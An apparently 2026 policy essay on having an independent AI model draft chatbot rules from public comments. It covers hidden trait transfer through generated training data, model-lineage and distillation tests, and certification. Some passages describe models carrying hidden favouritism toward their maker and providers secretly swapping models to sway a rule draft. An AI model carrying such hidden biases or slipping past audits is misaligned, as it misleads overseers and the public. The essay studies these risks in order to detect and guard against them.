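The training examples can transmit traits much better than the constitution because they contain far more text. Kutasov and colleagues' advice dataset had 3 million tokens, nearly 90 times as many as the constitution. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes training models on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of documents generated from a short specification. That range includes the dataset sizes at which subliminal learning occurs. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) raises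 the possibility that models writing such data could pass on their own values without the developer noticing.

Suppose Anthropic had a rival's model draft amendments to Claude's constitution and then had Claude write the training examples as usual. Using the outside mediator would remove Claude's influence from the drafting, but Claude's traits could still pass into the next Claude through the examples. This is an inference from the experiments on subliminal learning and from Anthropic's description of its training. Nobody appears to have tested it on a real rule document.

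The generator and the student may also be closely related. In work by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 helped write the advice examples and was then trained on them. If the next model starts from a newly trained base model, hidden transfer should usually be weaker.

A model that trains on its own ordinary output shouldn't acquire a new trait this way. When the teacher in Gisler and colleagues' experiment wasn't told to love anything, its paraphrases of sentences about dolphins and eagles didn't significantly change the student's preferences. The risk is that an existing trait survives into the next generation. For example, Claude's slight favouritism towards Anthropic might pass from a finished Claude model to a new one, even if the constitution told Claude to be impartial about its maker.

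A developer can use an outside generator instead. In the experiments in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude models helped train an open-weight OpenAI model by writing documents and test questions from a set of rules and judging the OpenAI model's answers. But giving a rival's model this job would give it far more visible influence than having it draft a few rules, because it would interpret every vague rule in thousands of examples, which few people would have time to read.

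### Looking for hidden traits afterwards

A developer could test the generator for unwanted traits before using it, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. This is worth doing, but it can't show exactly how much of a trait would pass to the governed model. In some of Tang and colleagues' experiments, teacher models with similar preferences passed them on to quite different degrees, depending on how they had learned them.

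Another option is to search the finished dataset. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to recover the instruction that the teacher had when it wrote the data. They score a possible instruction s by how badly it predicts the teacher's outputs:

loss(s) = average of −log p(output | question, s)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to an output when given that instruction. If the data is unlimited and unfiltered, and the same model does the scoring, the teacher's real instruction has the lowest loss. The method searches for readable text with a low loss. When teachers told to love an animal generated datasets of numbers, 18 of the 20 instructions recovered from those datasets named the right animal.

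A dataset based on a rule document would be harder to search, because the recovered text would probably describe the rules and could miss slight favouritism towards the developer. It might help to have two generators write examples from the same rules, run the search on both datasets and look for differences.

Testing only for the expected trait can also miss related ones. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students often picked up something related to the teacher's trait. For example, a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of 900 cases, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own. The study tested only teachers and students that started from the same model. Even so, a developer that checks whether its model has become too kind to the company should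 also check whether it has become too kind to AI companies in general.

The most direct test would be to train two copies of the governed model on examples from different generators, using the same rules and questions. The developer could then compare how the copies treat news about the company, as Finke and Casper did for finished models. If the copy trained on the developer's own examples were consistently more favorable to the company, changing the mediator alone wouldn't be enough.

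## Which outside model should be used, and in what role?

For most exercises, the best approach is probably to have someone other than the developer run an open-weight model, which drafts rules from the public's comments without access to the developer's draft. A rival's best closed model will often read the comments more carefully, and a fully public model is easier to inspect. But an open-weight model can be fairly capable and still let an outsider repeat the whole exercise years later.

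| | Rival's closed model | Open-weight model run by a third party | Public or academic model | Developer's separate training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Maker has no reason to protect the developer, but shares some industry interests | Same, unless the developer made the model | Maker has no AI business to protect | Same company, same interests |
| Lineage | Probably separate, but outsiders can't see the training data | Outsiders can compare weights, but rarely see the data | Outsiders can inspect weights and data | New weights, much the same data |
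| Error | Slightly different mistakes | Slightly different mistakes | Slightly different mistakes, and probably more of them | Almost as different as a rival's |
| Operation | Rival controls the service | Third party controls everything | Third party controls everything | Developer controls everything |
| Capability | Highest | Usually lower | Lower still | Up to the developer's best |
| Reproducibility | Poor, because the rival can change or withdraw the model | Good, if somebody keeps the exact files | Best, because the data and code are public too | Poor, unless the developer releases the model |

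Closed models do badly on operation because their makers can change how they behave. Finke and Casper report that xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to Grok's hidden instructions, aimed at sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A developer that rents a rival's model writes its own instructions, but it can't check whether the rival has added others.

Developers have many open-weight models to choose from. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026) lists Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Google, Z.AI and Mistral among the companies that release weights. OpenAI also releases weights, though its models wouldn't suit an exercise on OpenAI's own rules.

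### What a separate training run removes

A model first learns from an enormous amount of general text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and, at some companies, a rule document. The circularity worry is mostly about this later training, because that is when the model learns a particular reading of the rules.

A developer can avoid the problem by training a new model from scratch and teaching it to summarize using no examples based on the rule document. The developer would also have to keep its existing models' outputs out of the training data, since those can carry hidden traits. If it repeated its usual post-training, the new model would learn the old reading of the rules.

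A retrained model would still learn from much the same general text, which probably includes the published rule document and much discussion of the company's chatbot. The same company staff would still decide what counts as a good summary. Chen's results suggest that using the company's own model adds little overlap in mistakes. The conflict of interest is a bigger problem, and retraining can't remove it.

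### Can a public model do the job?

Schlag calls a model "fully open" if its makers share everything, including the training data and code. His examples include Olmo, from the American research institute AI2, and Apertus, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Schlag helps lead the Apertus project.

The project released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) says to expect Apertus 2 in "months, not years". The newest Olmo model in the technical report *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) is the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1.

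Neither is a leading model, and EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) quotes Schlag saying that Apertus isn't about competing with the frontier models of private companies. For a mediator, the most worrying weakness is handling long inputs. A thousand comments of 100 words each come to roughly 130,000 tokens. Apertus 1.5 accepts twice that, but its accuracy drops as inputs get longer. On RULER, a set of artificial tests of finding and combining information in long texts, the 70B model scored 92% with 8,000 tokens, 66% with 128,000 and 46% with 256,000. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored 95% at both 128,000 and 256,000. Olmo 3.1 scored 61% at 64,000 tokens and can't take inputs of either of those lengths.

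An operator could give Apertus the comments in batches of about 32,000 tokens, the length at which it scored 85%. But a person or model would then have to merge the summaries, and a complaint that appears once or twice in each batch could easily disappear.

Apertus may also refuse to process some comments. On a set of requests that look harmful but mostly aren't, the 70B model refused 3% after its instruction training and 68% after the later alignment stages. Xu and colleagues caution that some of those requests should be refused. Still, people commenting on a chatbot's rules will write about sex, suicide and extremism, so the operator should count how many comments the mediator refuses to summarize. Xu and colleagues also released earlier checkpoints, so the operator could switch to one that refuses less, which wouldn't normally be possible with a closed model.

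Apertus looks more useful for public input exercises in several languages. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* (2026) reports that the company Artificialy often prefers it for translation, especially between Switzerland's national languages or when documents are sensitive. A developer could use Apertus to translate comments and a stronger model to draft from the translations.

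An open model may still have learned from other developers' models, but its advantage is that outsiders can find this out. Apertus 1.5 sometimes claims that another company made it, particularly in less common languages, although its later training data names no other provider as its maker. Xu and colleagues suspect that it picked this up from AI-written web pages or from other models' published reasoning. They also trained the 70B model on answers from a pool of 24 models, as ranked by a Qwen model. The fine-tuning data for Apertus 1.0 included about 300,000 examples from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so that version probably learned from OpenAI's outputs.

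Olmo and Apertus aren't fully independent of each other either. The preference training for both Apertus versions reused prompts, but not answers, from the Olmo project. A developer that put both models on a panel would get less variety than it might expect from models with separate makers.

Anyone who wants to repeat an exercise also has to keep the exact version of the model. The Swiss AI Initiative's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, advises users to download new weights every six months, partly because the project handles data-deletion requests through updates.

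### Whose values does Apertus have?

Apertus has its own rule document, now called the Apertus Charter. According to *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on version 1.0, the project's team rather than the public wrote its 11 articles, basing them on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. The team then surveyed 163 Swiss residents. On average across the articles, 97.3% agreed that chatbots should follow them, excluding neutral answers and people who failed an attention check.

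This is weak evidence that the charter says what Swiss people would have written. Respondents had to judge each article, with its three to nine clauses, as a whole and with no alternative to compare it with. Their rankings of the articles were more informative. They put using verified facts and sound reasoning far ahead of everything else, and collective decision-making, probably the most distinctively Swiss article, among the least important. The team planned to open the charter to broader participation, but Schlag's 2026 slides still describe it as "our current view".

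The team used Alibaba's Qwen models to apply the charter. For version 1.0, they gave Qwen3-32B the charter and had it score answers on controversial subjects from 1 to 9. They tested the scoring by having the same model make a good answer worse in steps, then checking whether it ranked the versions correctly. That shows the judge was consistent, but not that its standard for a worse answer matched anyone else's. Schlag's slides mention "a diversity" of open-weight judges, but the charter judges named in the two technical reports are both Qwen models.

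To train the 8B version of Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B write feedback on how each answer could follow the charter better, and trained the model towards the answer it would have given with that feedback. They also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers. It then followed the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4% with Qwen's feedback, but its maths performance fell by about 3%. They chose Qwen for that reason, not for its independence from Apertus. The result gives some support to using the governed model to test how a rule works in practice, but it isn't evidence about which model is better at reading public comments.

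The released 70B model did not go through this stage because the stage seemed to damage maths performance. Xu and colleagues later traced the damage to mismatched software settings.

A mediator's own rules could affect what it drafts. Under its charter, Apertus should prefer consensus and "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". If many participants wanted a radical change, a model trained to prefer small steps might write a milder rule. The system prompt recommended for Apertus 1.0 includes the same preference, so an operator should write a new prompt. Nobody appears to have measured whether the charter changes Apertus's summaries, and Finke and Casper's study of favouritism didn't include any public model.

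### Four jobs for an outside model

An outside model used as the *sole drafter* replaces the developer's model. This keeps the developer's reading of the current rules out of the draft but introduces the outside model's habits, and reviewers have no second draft to help them notice those habits or find missing clauses. A model weaker than the developer's own is poorly suited to this role.

A *blind second drafter* gets the same comments and instructions as the developer's model but doesn't see that model's draft. A model that has read another draft may use the same headings and overlook the same things. Comparing blind drafts can reveal clauses that either model left out or made up, but not an objection that both left out. Somebody also has to decide which differences matter, and if the developer's model merges the drafts, it regains much of the control the exercise was meant to take away.

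A *critic* reads the developer's draft alongside the comments and looks for clauses with too little support and objections that no clause addresses. Reviewing its criticisms takes less work than reviewing a second draft, especially if the critic has to cite the comments behind each one. But the critic starts from the developer's headings, so it will probably find a badly worded rule more easily than a subject the draft leaves out.

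Kim and colleagues found two problems when one model judges another's exam answers, and both could affect a critic. The judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. This inflation was greater for models from the judge's own company, which is a reason to choose an outside critic. The judges also gave too little credit to models more accurate than themselves, so a public model criticising a stronger model's draft may raise many false alarms. These are tolerable if a reviewer can dismiss each one by reading a few comments.

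As *one member of a panel*, an outside model drafts alongside several others. A majority vote is good at removing one model's inventions, but it can also remove a minority demand that only one model included. Suppose three models each have an independent 30% chance of including a rare demand. At least two will include it 22% of the time, and at least one will include it 66% of the time, though the second figure would be lower in practice because real models' mistakes overlap. So it's better for people to check every clause that any model proposes than to let the models vote.

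### An invented example with two drafts

Suppose a company asks 1,000 people how its chatbot should answer health questions. The company's model and an outside model each draft rules from the comments without seeing the other's draft. The clauses and numbers in this example are made up.

| Clause | Company's model | Outside model | Comments asking for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question before adding warnings | Yes | Yes | 310 |
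| Always use inclusive language | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Suggest a doctor when symptoms could be serious | Yes | No | 120 |
| Never promote the company's paid health service | No | Yes | 85 |
| Don't keep sending people with rare illnesses back to doctors who couldn't help them | No | No | 12 |

Reviewers start with only the two drafts, so they don't know the numbers in the last column. The drafts differ on doctors and the paid service, so the reviewers search the comments on those subjects. They find plenty of support for both clauses and keep them. The comparison reveals one omission by the outside model and one by the company's model.

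A single draft that leaves out the paid service suggests favouritism but can't prove it, because the omission could be chance. Repeat drafts from each model could rule out chance, but the models might still differ because they prioritise different information.

Two clauses appear in both drafts, but only four people asked for the one on inclusive language. Both models may have added it because such rules are common in their training data. A reviewer who relied on agreement between the drafts would treat the two clauses as equally well supported and report inclusive language as something the public wanted.

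The demand about rare illnesses is missing from both drafts, perhaps because both models counted those 12 comments among the complaints about excessive warnings. A reviewer might come across them while checking the clause about doctors, but only because the subjects happen to overlap. Reading a random sample of the comments is more dependable. A sample of 200 of the 1,000 has a 93% chance of including at least one of the 12, and a 73% chance of including two or more. Reading it takes a person perhaps a couple of hours and can reveal demands that every model misses.

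### Anthropic's check with a rival's grader

In November 2025, Anthropic used a rival's model to check its own model, but for grading rather than drafting. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on American political topics. The requests in each pair take opposite sides. For example, one might ask for an essay supporting a policy and the other for an essay opposing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers of six models, two of them Claude models, and a pair counted as even-handed if neither answer was clearly more helpful.

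Anthropic then had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a subsample based on 250 prompts. It agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time. Another Claude model, Opus 4.1, agreed with Sonnet 94% of the time, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed only 85% of the time.

The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs were even-handed and two graders would often agree by luck. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes for the test, also gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

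κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55 for GPT-5 and Sonnet and 0.76 for the two Claude models. With 92% observed agreement, a kappa of 0.55 implies that chance would have produced about 82%. Anthropic considers the human figure a better comparison than either kappa or the raw percentages, but kappa shows a larger difference between the two pairs of graders than the raw 92% and 94% do.

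The graders' overall even-handedness scores for the tested models had a correlation of 0.86, compared with more than 0.99 for the two Claude graders. With only six scores per grader, one unusual model could change the correlation a lot. The main results showed no obvious favouritism, since Sonnet scored Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 slightly above both Claude models.

The disagreements were more useful than the agreement. The largest gap was for Meta's Llama 4, so Anthropic's staff read those answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one answer was polite and neutral but never did what the user had asked. In others, both answers helped but one argued much better. The two models weighted parts of the same instructions differently, which Anthropic would have been unlikely to notice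 with only Claude graders.

Grading is much easier to check than drafting. Each grader saw the same two answers and had three options, so anyone could count how often they agreed. A drafter chooses what to mention from a thousand comments, so two drafts have no matching list of decisions to compare. The models that Najera and colleagues tested also agreed far less when they came up with their own themes for comments than when they chose from fixed categories. Anthropic's 92% is therefore weak evidence that Claude and GPT-5 would draft the same rules.

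## How can anyone check that two models were trained separately?

A different brand name doesn't show that a company trained its own model from scratch. In March 2026, the coding company Cursor released Composer 2 without saying it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. VentureBeat reported that a developer intercepted Cursor's traffic and found "kimi-k2p5" in the model's ID. Cursor then confirmed the connection. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model had gone into the Kimi base.

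Official records don't help much. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, document no parent model. Nobody verifies the parents that people do list.

A company can build on someone else's model by copying the weights (the trained parameters) and continuing to train them, as Cursor did. It can also start from fresh random weights and train on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. A mediator built either way would not have an independent lineage, but a test for copied weights can miss distillation completely.

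Distillation may be common among the models that would otherwise make good mediators. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, MeriTalk reported. Four of the six (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI) are also on Schlag's list of seven open-weight developers. Some of the accusations are in dispute. When US officials made a similar claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, researchers objected that there was no evidence for it, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

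### Comparing the weights

The most rigorous test needs the weights of both models. It comes from Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to disprove, is that the two models started from independent random weights. The test works like this:

1. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small units, and their order is arbitrary. If you swap unit 12 with unit 500, along with their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers.
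2. The starting weights are random and training treats all the units alike. A copy of model A with its units shuffled was therefore just as likely to come out of training as the real A.
3. The tester makes, say, 99 shuffled copies of A, and measures how similar the real A and each copy are to model B.
4. If the models are independent, the real A is no more likely than any of the copies to be the closest to B. If B is a fine-tuned version of A, unit 12 in B still resembles unit 12 in A, so the real A stands out.

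The p-value is the real model's rank:

p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar to B as the real A) / (99 + 1)

Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 with Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tuned version of it. The real Llama 2 was closer to Vicuna than any of the 99 copies were, so the p-value was 0.01. If the models had been independent, this would have happened only one time in a hundred. The probability that they are independent also depends on how plausible copying was to begin with, so it is not necessarily 1%.

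When they compared Llama 2 with the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, p was 0.98, because 97 of the 99 copies were at least as similar as the real model. Independent pairs produce every p-value from 0.01 to 1 equally often, so 0.98 is no better a result than 0.30, and it doesn't mean there is a 98% chance that the models are independent.

The p-value is exact, whatever data the models learned from, because the shuffled copies provide the comparison and nobody has to guess how similar unrelated models usually are. But 99 copies can't give a p-value below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also used a faster method. It pairs each unit in A with its closest match in B, then checks whether the matches fall in the same order. For independent models, the order of the matches is random.

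They tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share an architecture. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer to store in the usual format. One of the related models, Llemma, had gone through further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

Someone could hide a copy by shuffling its units after training, which would defeat the basic test. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version of the test for this case and for models with different architectures. In many current models, each unit combines two signals, called "gate" and "up". Anyone who shuffles the units has to move both signals together, or the model will stop working properly. The tester therefore matches the units of the two models twice, once by each signal, and checks whether the two sets of matches agree, which in unrelated models happens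 only by chance.

This version worked on models of different sizes and identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It also detected a copy after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 layers with a newly trained layer. For architectures without the two signals, the tester first trains a substitute layer that has them. The result is no longer an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs.

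Both versions work on closed models only if the companies give the tester the weights. An auditor comparing Claude with an open-weight mediator would need Anthropic's cooperation, and one comparing Claude with GPT would also need OpenAI's. Testing open-weight models is getting easier. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes, and gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

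Neither version can show whether one model is the other's parent, its child, or a sibling with the same parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to infer which model came from which, but a model related in any of these ways would be unsuitable as a mediator.

### Looking for traces of the training order

The second test, from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), doesn't require access to the models' weights. It relies on language models remembering text from late in their training slightly better than earlier text. Developers normally shuffle their training data into a random order, so only a model that came from that training run should show any trace of that order.

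To check whether a mediator was derived from the governed model, an auditor would sample the governed model's training texts and record when each one appeared in training. The auditor would then measure the probability the mediator assigns to each text and subtract the probability an unrelated model assigns to it, because some texts are easier for any model to predict. If the mediator consistently assigns higher adjusted probabilities to the later texts, it probably comes from the same training run. An independent model should show no such pattern, even if it was trained on the same texts in a different order.

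Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Three of the hardest to detect had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so fine-tuning had hidden their origin only by damaging them.

The governed model's developer has to disclose part of its training data, in order. It may not want to, for copyright or competitive reasons, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only a harmless part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The mediator's owner only has to let the auditor query the mediator. Ideally the service would return probabilities, but text alone can be enough. With 3 million text samples from one OLMo model, asking for a single word after each gave a p-value of 0.00016. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that the queries for a typical test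 would cost $179 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini. If the governed model is closed, getting its training data would be much harder than paying for the queries.

This test also shows why failing to reject independence doesn't prove it. The correlation between training order and probability is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1. Suppose a mediator really is a fine-tuned copy of the governed model, and the correlation is 0.01. The strength of the evidence, in standard errors, is roughly:

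z = 0.01 × √(number of texts)

If an auditor tests a copied mediator with 1,000 texts, z is about 0.3 and a typical p-value is 0.38, so the auditor would find no sign of copying. With a million texts, z is 10 for the same mediator and the p-value is around 10⁻²³.

Researchers designed these tests to catch people who copy models, where the main danger is a false accusation. Someone certifying a mediator has to worry about missing a copy instead. A certificate should therefore include how often the same test, with the same number of texts, caught known copies. An auditor could fine-tune 60 copies of the governed model in various ways and test them all. If the test caught every one, it would very probably miss fewer than 5% of copies made in those ways, since a test that missed 5% would catch all 60 only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

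The developer could also cheat by giving the auditor a false training order, which would make any mediator look independent. To guard against this, the auditor should first run the test on the governed model, where a genuine order should give a tiny p-value. Kuditipudi and colleagues found an innocent case of a wrong order in one Pythia model. It showed no trace of its documented training order (p = 0.91) but a very clear trace of another dataset's order (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰), so its documentation was probably wrong.

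A variant of the test needs only text written by the suspected copy, so in principle an auditor could apply it to a mediator's draft rules. One method needs several hundred thousand tokens, far more than any rule document contains. Another needs only a few hundred, but requires repeating the last part of the governed model's training several times with the data reshuffled. When Kuditipudi and colleagues simulated this with existing 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, though a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. The retraining would probably be too expensive for a leading commercial model.

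### Comparing answers with control models

The third test is the easiest to run, because it needs only ordinary access to both models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send both models the same short, random prompts and compare the first token of each answer:

similarity = prompts on which both models give the same token / all prompts

Unrelated models often agree too, so the tester also measures how similar the mediator is to control models known to be unrelated to it. The tester reports a family relationship only if the mediator is significantly more similar to the governed model than to every control.

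Nikolić and colleagues tested this on more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts, the test identified 80% to 90% of the models that were derived from another, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were correct. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and nobody was trying to fool the test.

A mediator that passes the test could still be derived from the governed model. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance of this, and the test catches 85% of derived models and, for simplicity, never flags an unrelated one. There is then a 3% chance that the mediator is derived and passes (0.20 × 0.15), and an 80% chance that it is unrelated and passes. After a pass, the chance that the mediator is derived is 0.03/0.83, or about 4%, which may be good enough for a low-stakes exercise.

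The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the relationships reported in the more varied of the two collections of models were real. If the controls are too unlike the governed model, any similar model looks like a relative. If a control is secretly a relative of the governed model, it can hide a real connection.

Using more prompts doesn't solve this, because it helped the test find more of the derived models but also made it report more pairs that were merely similar.

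The test may also wrongly reject a model from a separate training run by the same developer. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied it to two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same data. The two models produced the same token 80% of the time, while one of them matched its own fine-tuned version only 77% of the time. The test would have classified the two separately trained models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. However, the prompts came from text that was probably in the models' training data, so the models may have agreed more often than they would on random prompts.

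| | Weights | Training order | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester needs | Weights of both models | Ordered training data from one model, queries to the other | Queries to both models and to controls |
| Works on closed models? | Only if their owners share the weights | Yes, if one developer shares ordered data | Yes |
| Accuracy | Found all 69 related pairs | p of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of 40+ fine-tuned models | Found 80% to 90% of derived models |
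| False alarms | Exact control in the basic version | Exact control | 5% to 10% of reported relationships were wrong |

The training-order test is probably the best compromise when the mediator has open weights and the governed model is closed. The governed model's developer can keep its weights secret, and the auditor still gets an exact p-value.

### Detecting training on another model's answers

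The weight test is designed to count a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) confirmed on small models that a newer weight test treats distilled models the same way. It gave fine-tuned copies high scores and distilled models scores near zero, even though the distilled models had learned to imitate the original's outputs.

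The other two tests are harder to interpret for a distilled model. Such a model isn't strictly independent of its teacher's training run, so a trace of the training order could in principle survive. But Kuditipudi and colleagues tested models made by further training or by averaging weights, not by distillation. Distillation could also make two models' answers more alike, so the third test might detect a relationship without showing what kind it is.

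Other researchers have built tests specifically for distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) uses only the text that models currently produce. It identified the right teacher every time when tested on public models that other groups had made by further training models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents a different test that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's.

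Choosing the most likely teacher from a list is easier than showing that a mediator learned nothing from the governed model. A mediator may have had many teachers, as Apertus 1.5 did, some of them by accident, and a test that identifies only one would miss the others. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) says that most leading models "may already have been distilled from each other", which makes it hard to find examples of separately trained models for checking whether the tests work.

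So an auditor probably can't certify that a mediator has never learned from the governed model. The auditor could reasonably certify that the tests found no copied weights, that the mediator's maker declares no deliberate distillation, and that the governed model wasn't the most likely teacher among those tested. With a fully open model, the auditor could also search the training data.

### What a pass leaves open

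Two models can pass the weight test even if they learned from identical data. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same dataset, with different starting weights and a different data order. They ran four tests at each of four points in training, and only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce. The test was right because neither model came from the other, but the two could still share any blind spot that comes from the data.

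Nor does a pass guarantee different errors, rule out the weaker kinds of hidden trait transfer or remove a commercial interest.

### Is the model that passed the one doing the work?

The operator might use a different model from the one an auditor tested. Companies that sell access to models have a reason to do this, since smaller or compressed models cost less to run. According to *AgentProv* (2026), researchers compared 31 commercial services offering Llama models with the genuine models and found that 11 gave detectably different outputs.

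The basic method is to send the service prompts and check whether its answers have the same statistical pattern as the claimed model's. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the auditor needs only one answer per prompt and can use natural questions, so the service can't easily recognise the audit and behave well only while being audited. *KBF* (2026) instead uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where each model tends to repeat characteristic wrong answers.

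A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because the provider may have changed the hidden instructions or the setting that controls how random the answers are. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that many existing tests would mistake such a change for a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to tell the two apart. Honest changes of settings tend to shift all the answers a little, while sending some requests to a cheaper model produces a few answers very unlike the claimed model's.

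A more basic problem with a rival's closed model is that the auditor may have nothing trustworthy to compare it with. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a reseller's service with the official one, which can catch a dishonest reseller. But if the rival swapped the model, the official service itself would be suspect. Saving the model's answers on the day of the provenance test would at least let the auditor detect a later change.

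Cryptographic methods could eventually solve this. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way for a company to prove that it ran the promised computation while keeping its weights secret. To keep the overhead low, the method relies on the assumption that a provider gains from cheating only if it cheats on a sizeable share of requests. That makes sense for a company trying to save money, but not for one trying to influence a rival's rules. Such a company could run the promised model on thousands of comments and still influence the outcome by swapping in a different model for the single request that drafts the final rules. Statistical tests on large batches of answers would probably miss that swap too.

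An open-weight model that a third party runs is much easier to check. The auditor can compute a hash of the tested file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and the operator can check its copy against the hash before the exercise starts. To show that it used that file, the operator can publish the prompts, settings and random seeds along with the drafts. Anyone with suitable hardware can then rerun the final drafting step and see whether they get the same rules, allowing for small differences that different hardware can cause.

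## Who could certify the mediator?

Provenance tests and file hashes can show which model an operator ran, but someone the public has reason to believe must carry them out. That certifier could also check the rest of the exercise, because even an independent model is of little use if the developer gives it only half the comments. Nobody appears to certify mediators today, so the best guides are an old engineering standard and two recent attempts to check AI companies' claims.

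### What a certificate would have to cover

| Item | What the certifier would check | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Provenance tests and the maker's declaration about distillation | The mediator is a relative of the governed model |
| Interests | Who made the model, who runs it and who pays them | The operator depends on the developer for other work |
| Prompts and settings | Every instruction the model received | A prompt tells the model to drop demands that conflict with company policy |
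| Complete inputs | Whether every comment reached the model unaltered | Staff remove awkward comments as spam |
| Retained drafts | All the drafts, including rejected ones | The developer generates many drafts and keeps the one it likes |
| Human edits | Each change between the mediator's draft and the adopted rule, with a reason | Staff soften a rule and still credit it to the public |

Rejected drafts matter because a developer could keep generating drafts until one leaves out a rule it dislikes. If one draft in ten omits the rule by chance, a developer that generates 20 drafts has an 88% chance of getting at least one without it (1 − 0.9²⁰). It could then publish that draft with the genuine model, prompt and random seed, and anyone who reran the final step would get the same text. The operator can prevent this by announcing the number of drafts and their seeds before anyone has seen the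 comments.

Participants can help check the mediator's inputs. If the operator publishes a hash of each comment it gave the mediator, people can look for their own. If the developer drops 50 of 1,000 comments and 60 randomly chosen participants check, there is a 96% chance that at least one finds their comment missing. If it drops only 12, the chance falls to about 53%, so the certifier should also compare the mediator's input with the original submissions.

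The developer has the most control over the edits made after the draft, as in OpenAI's 2025 exercise. A certificate that covered only the mediator's work would leave out those edits.

The certifier should list the facts it checked and avoid calling the result "unbiased", which no available test can establish. U.S. law may be another reason to avoid the word. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) argues that the government can probably require AI companies to disclose plain facts about their rule documents but can't force them to describe a document as unbiased. By the same reasoning, a law could probably make a developer name its mediator, but a compulsory certificate of neutrality would be much harder to defend. A voluntary certificate wouldn't raise this problem.

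### An engineering standard for independent checking

IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers the verification and validation of systems and software. Verification means checking that a product meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. The standard describes three kinds of independence for the people who do this work:

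- Technical independence: the checkers did not help to build the system, and they form their own understanding of the problem.
- Managerial independence: a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developer's approval.
- Financial independence: someone other than the developer controls the checkers' budget.

A university team could have the first kind without the other two. If the developer paid the team monthly and could stop paying at any time, the team would have a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, even if its tests were good.

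A certifier can verify that the operator used the agreed prompt and all the comments. But public comments aren't a list of requirements, so judging whether a draft reflects what people wanted is validation, and the people who wrote the comments can do that best. One certifier may therefore not be enough.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

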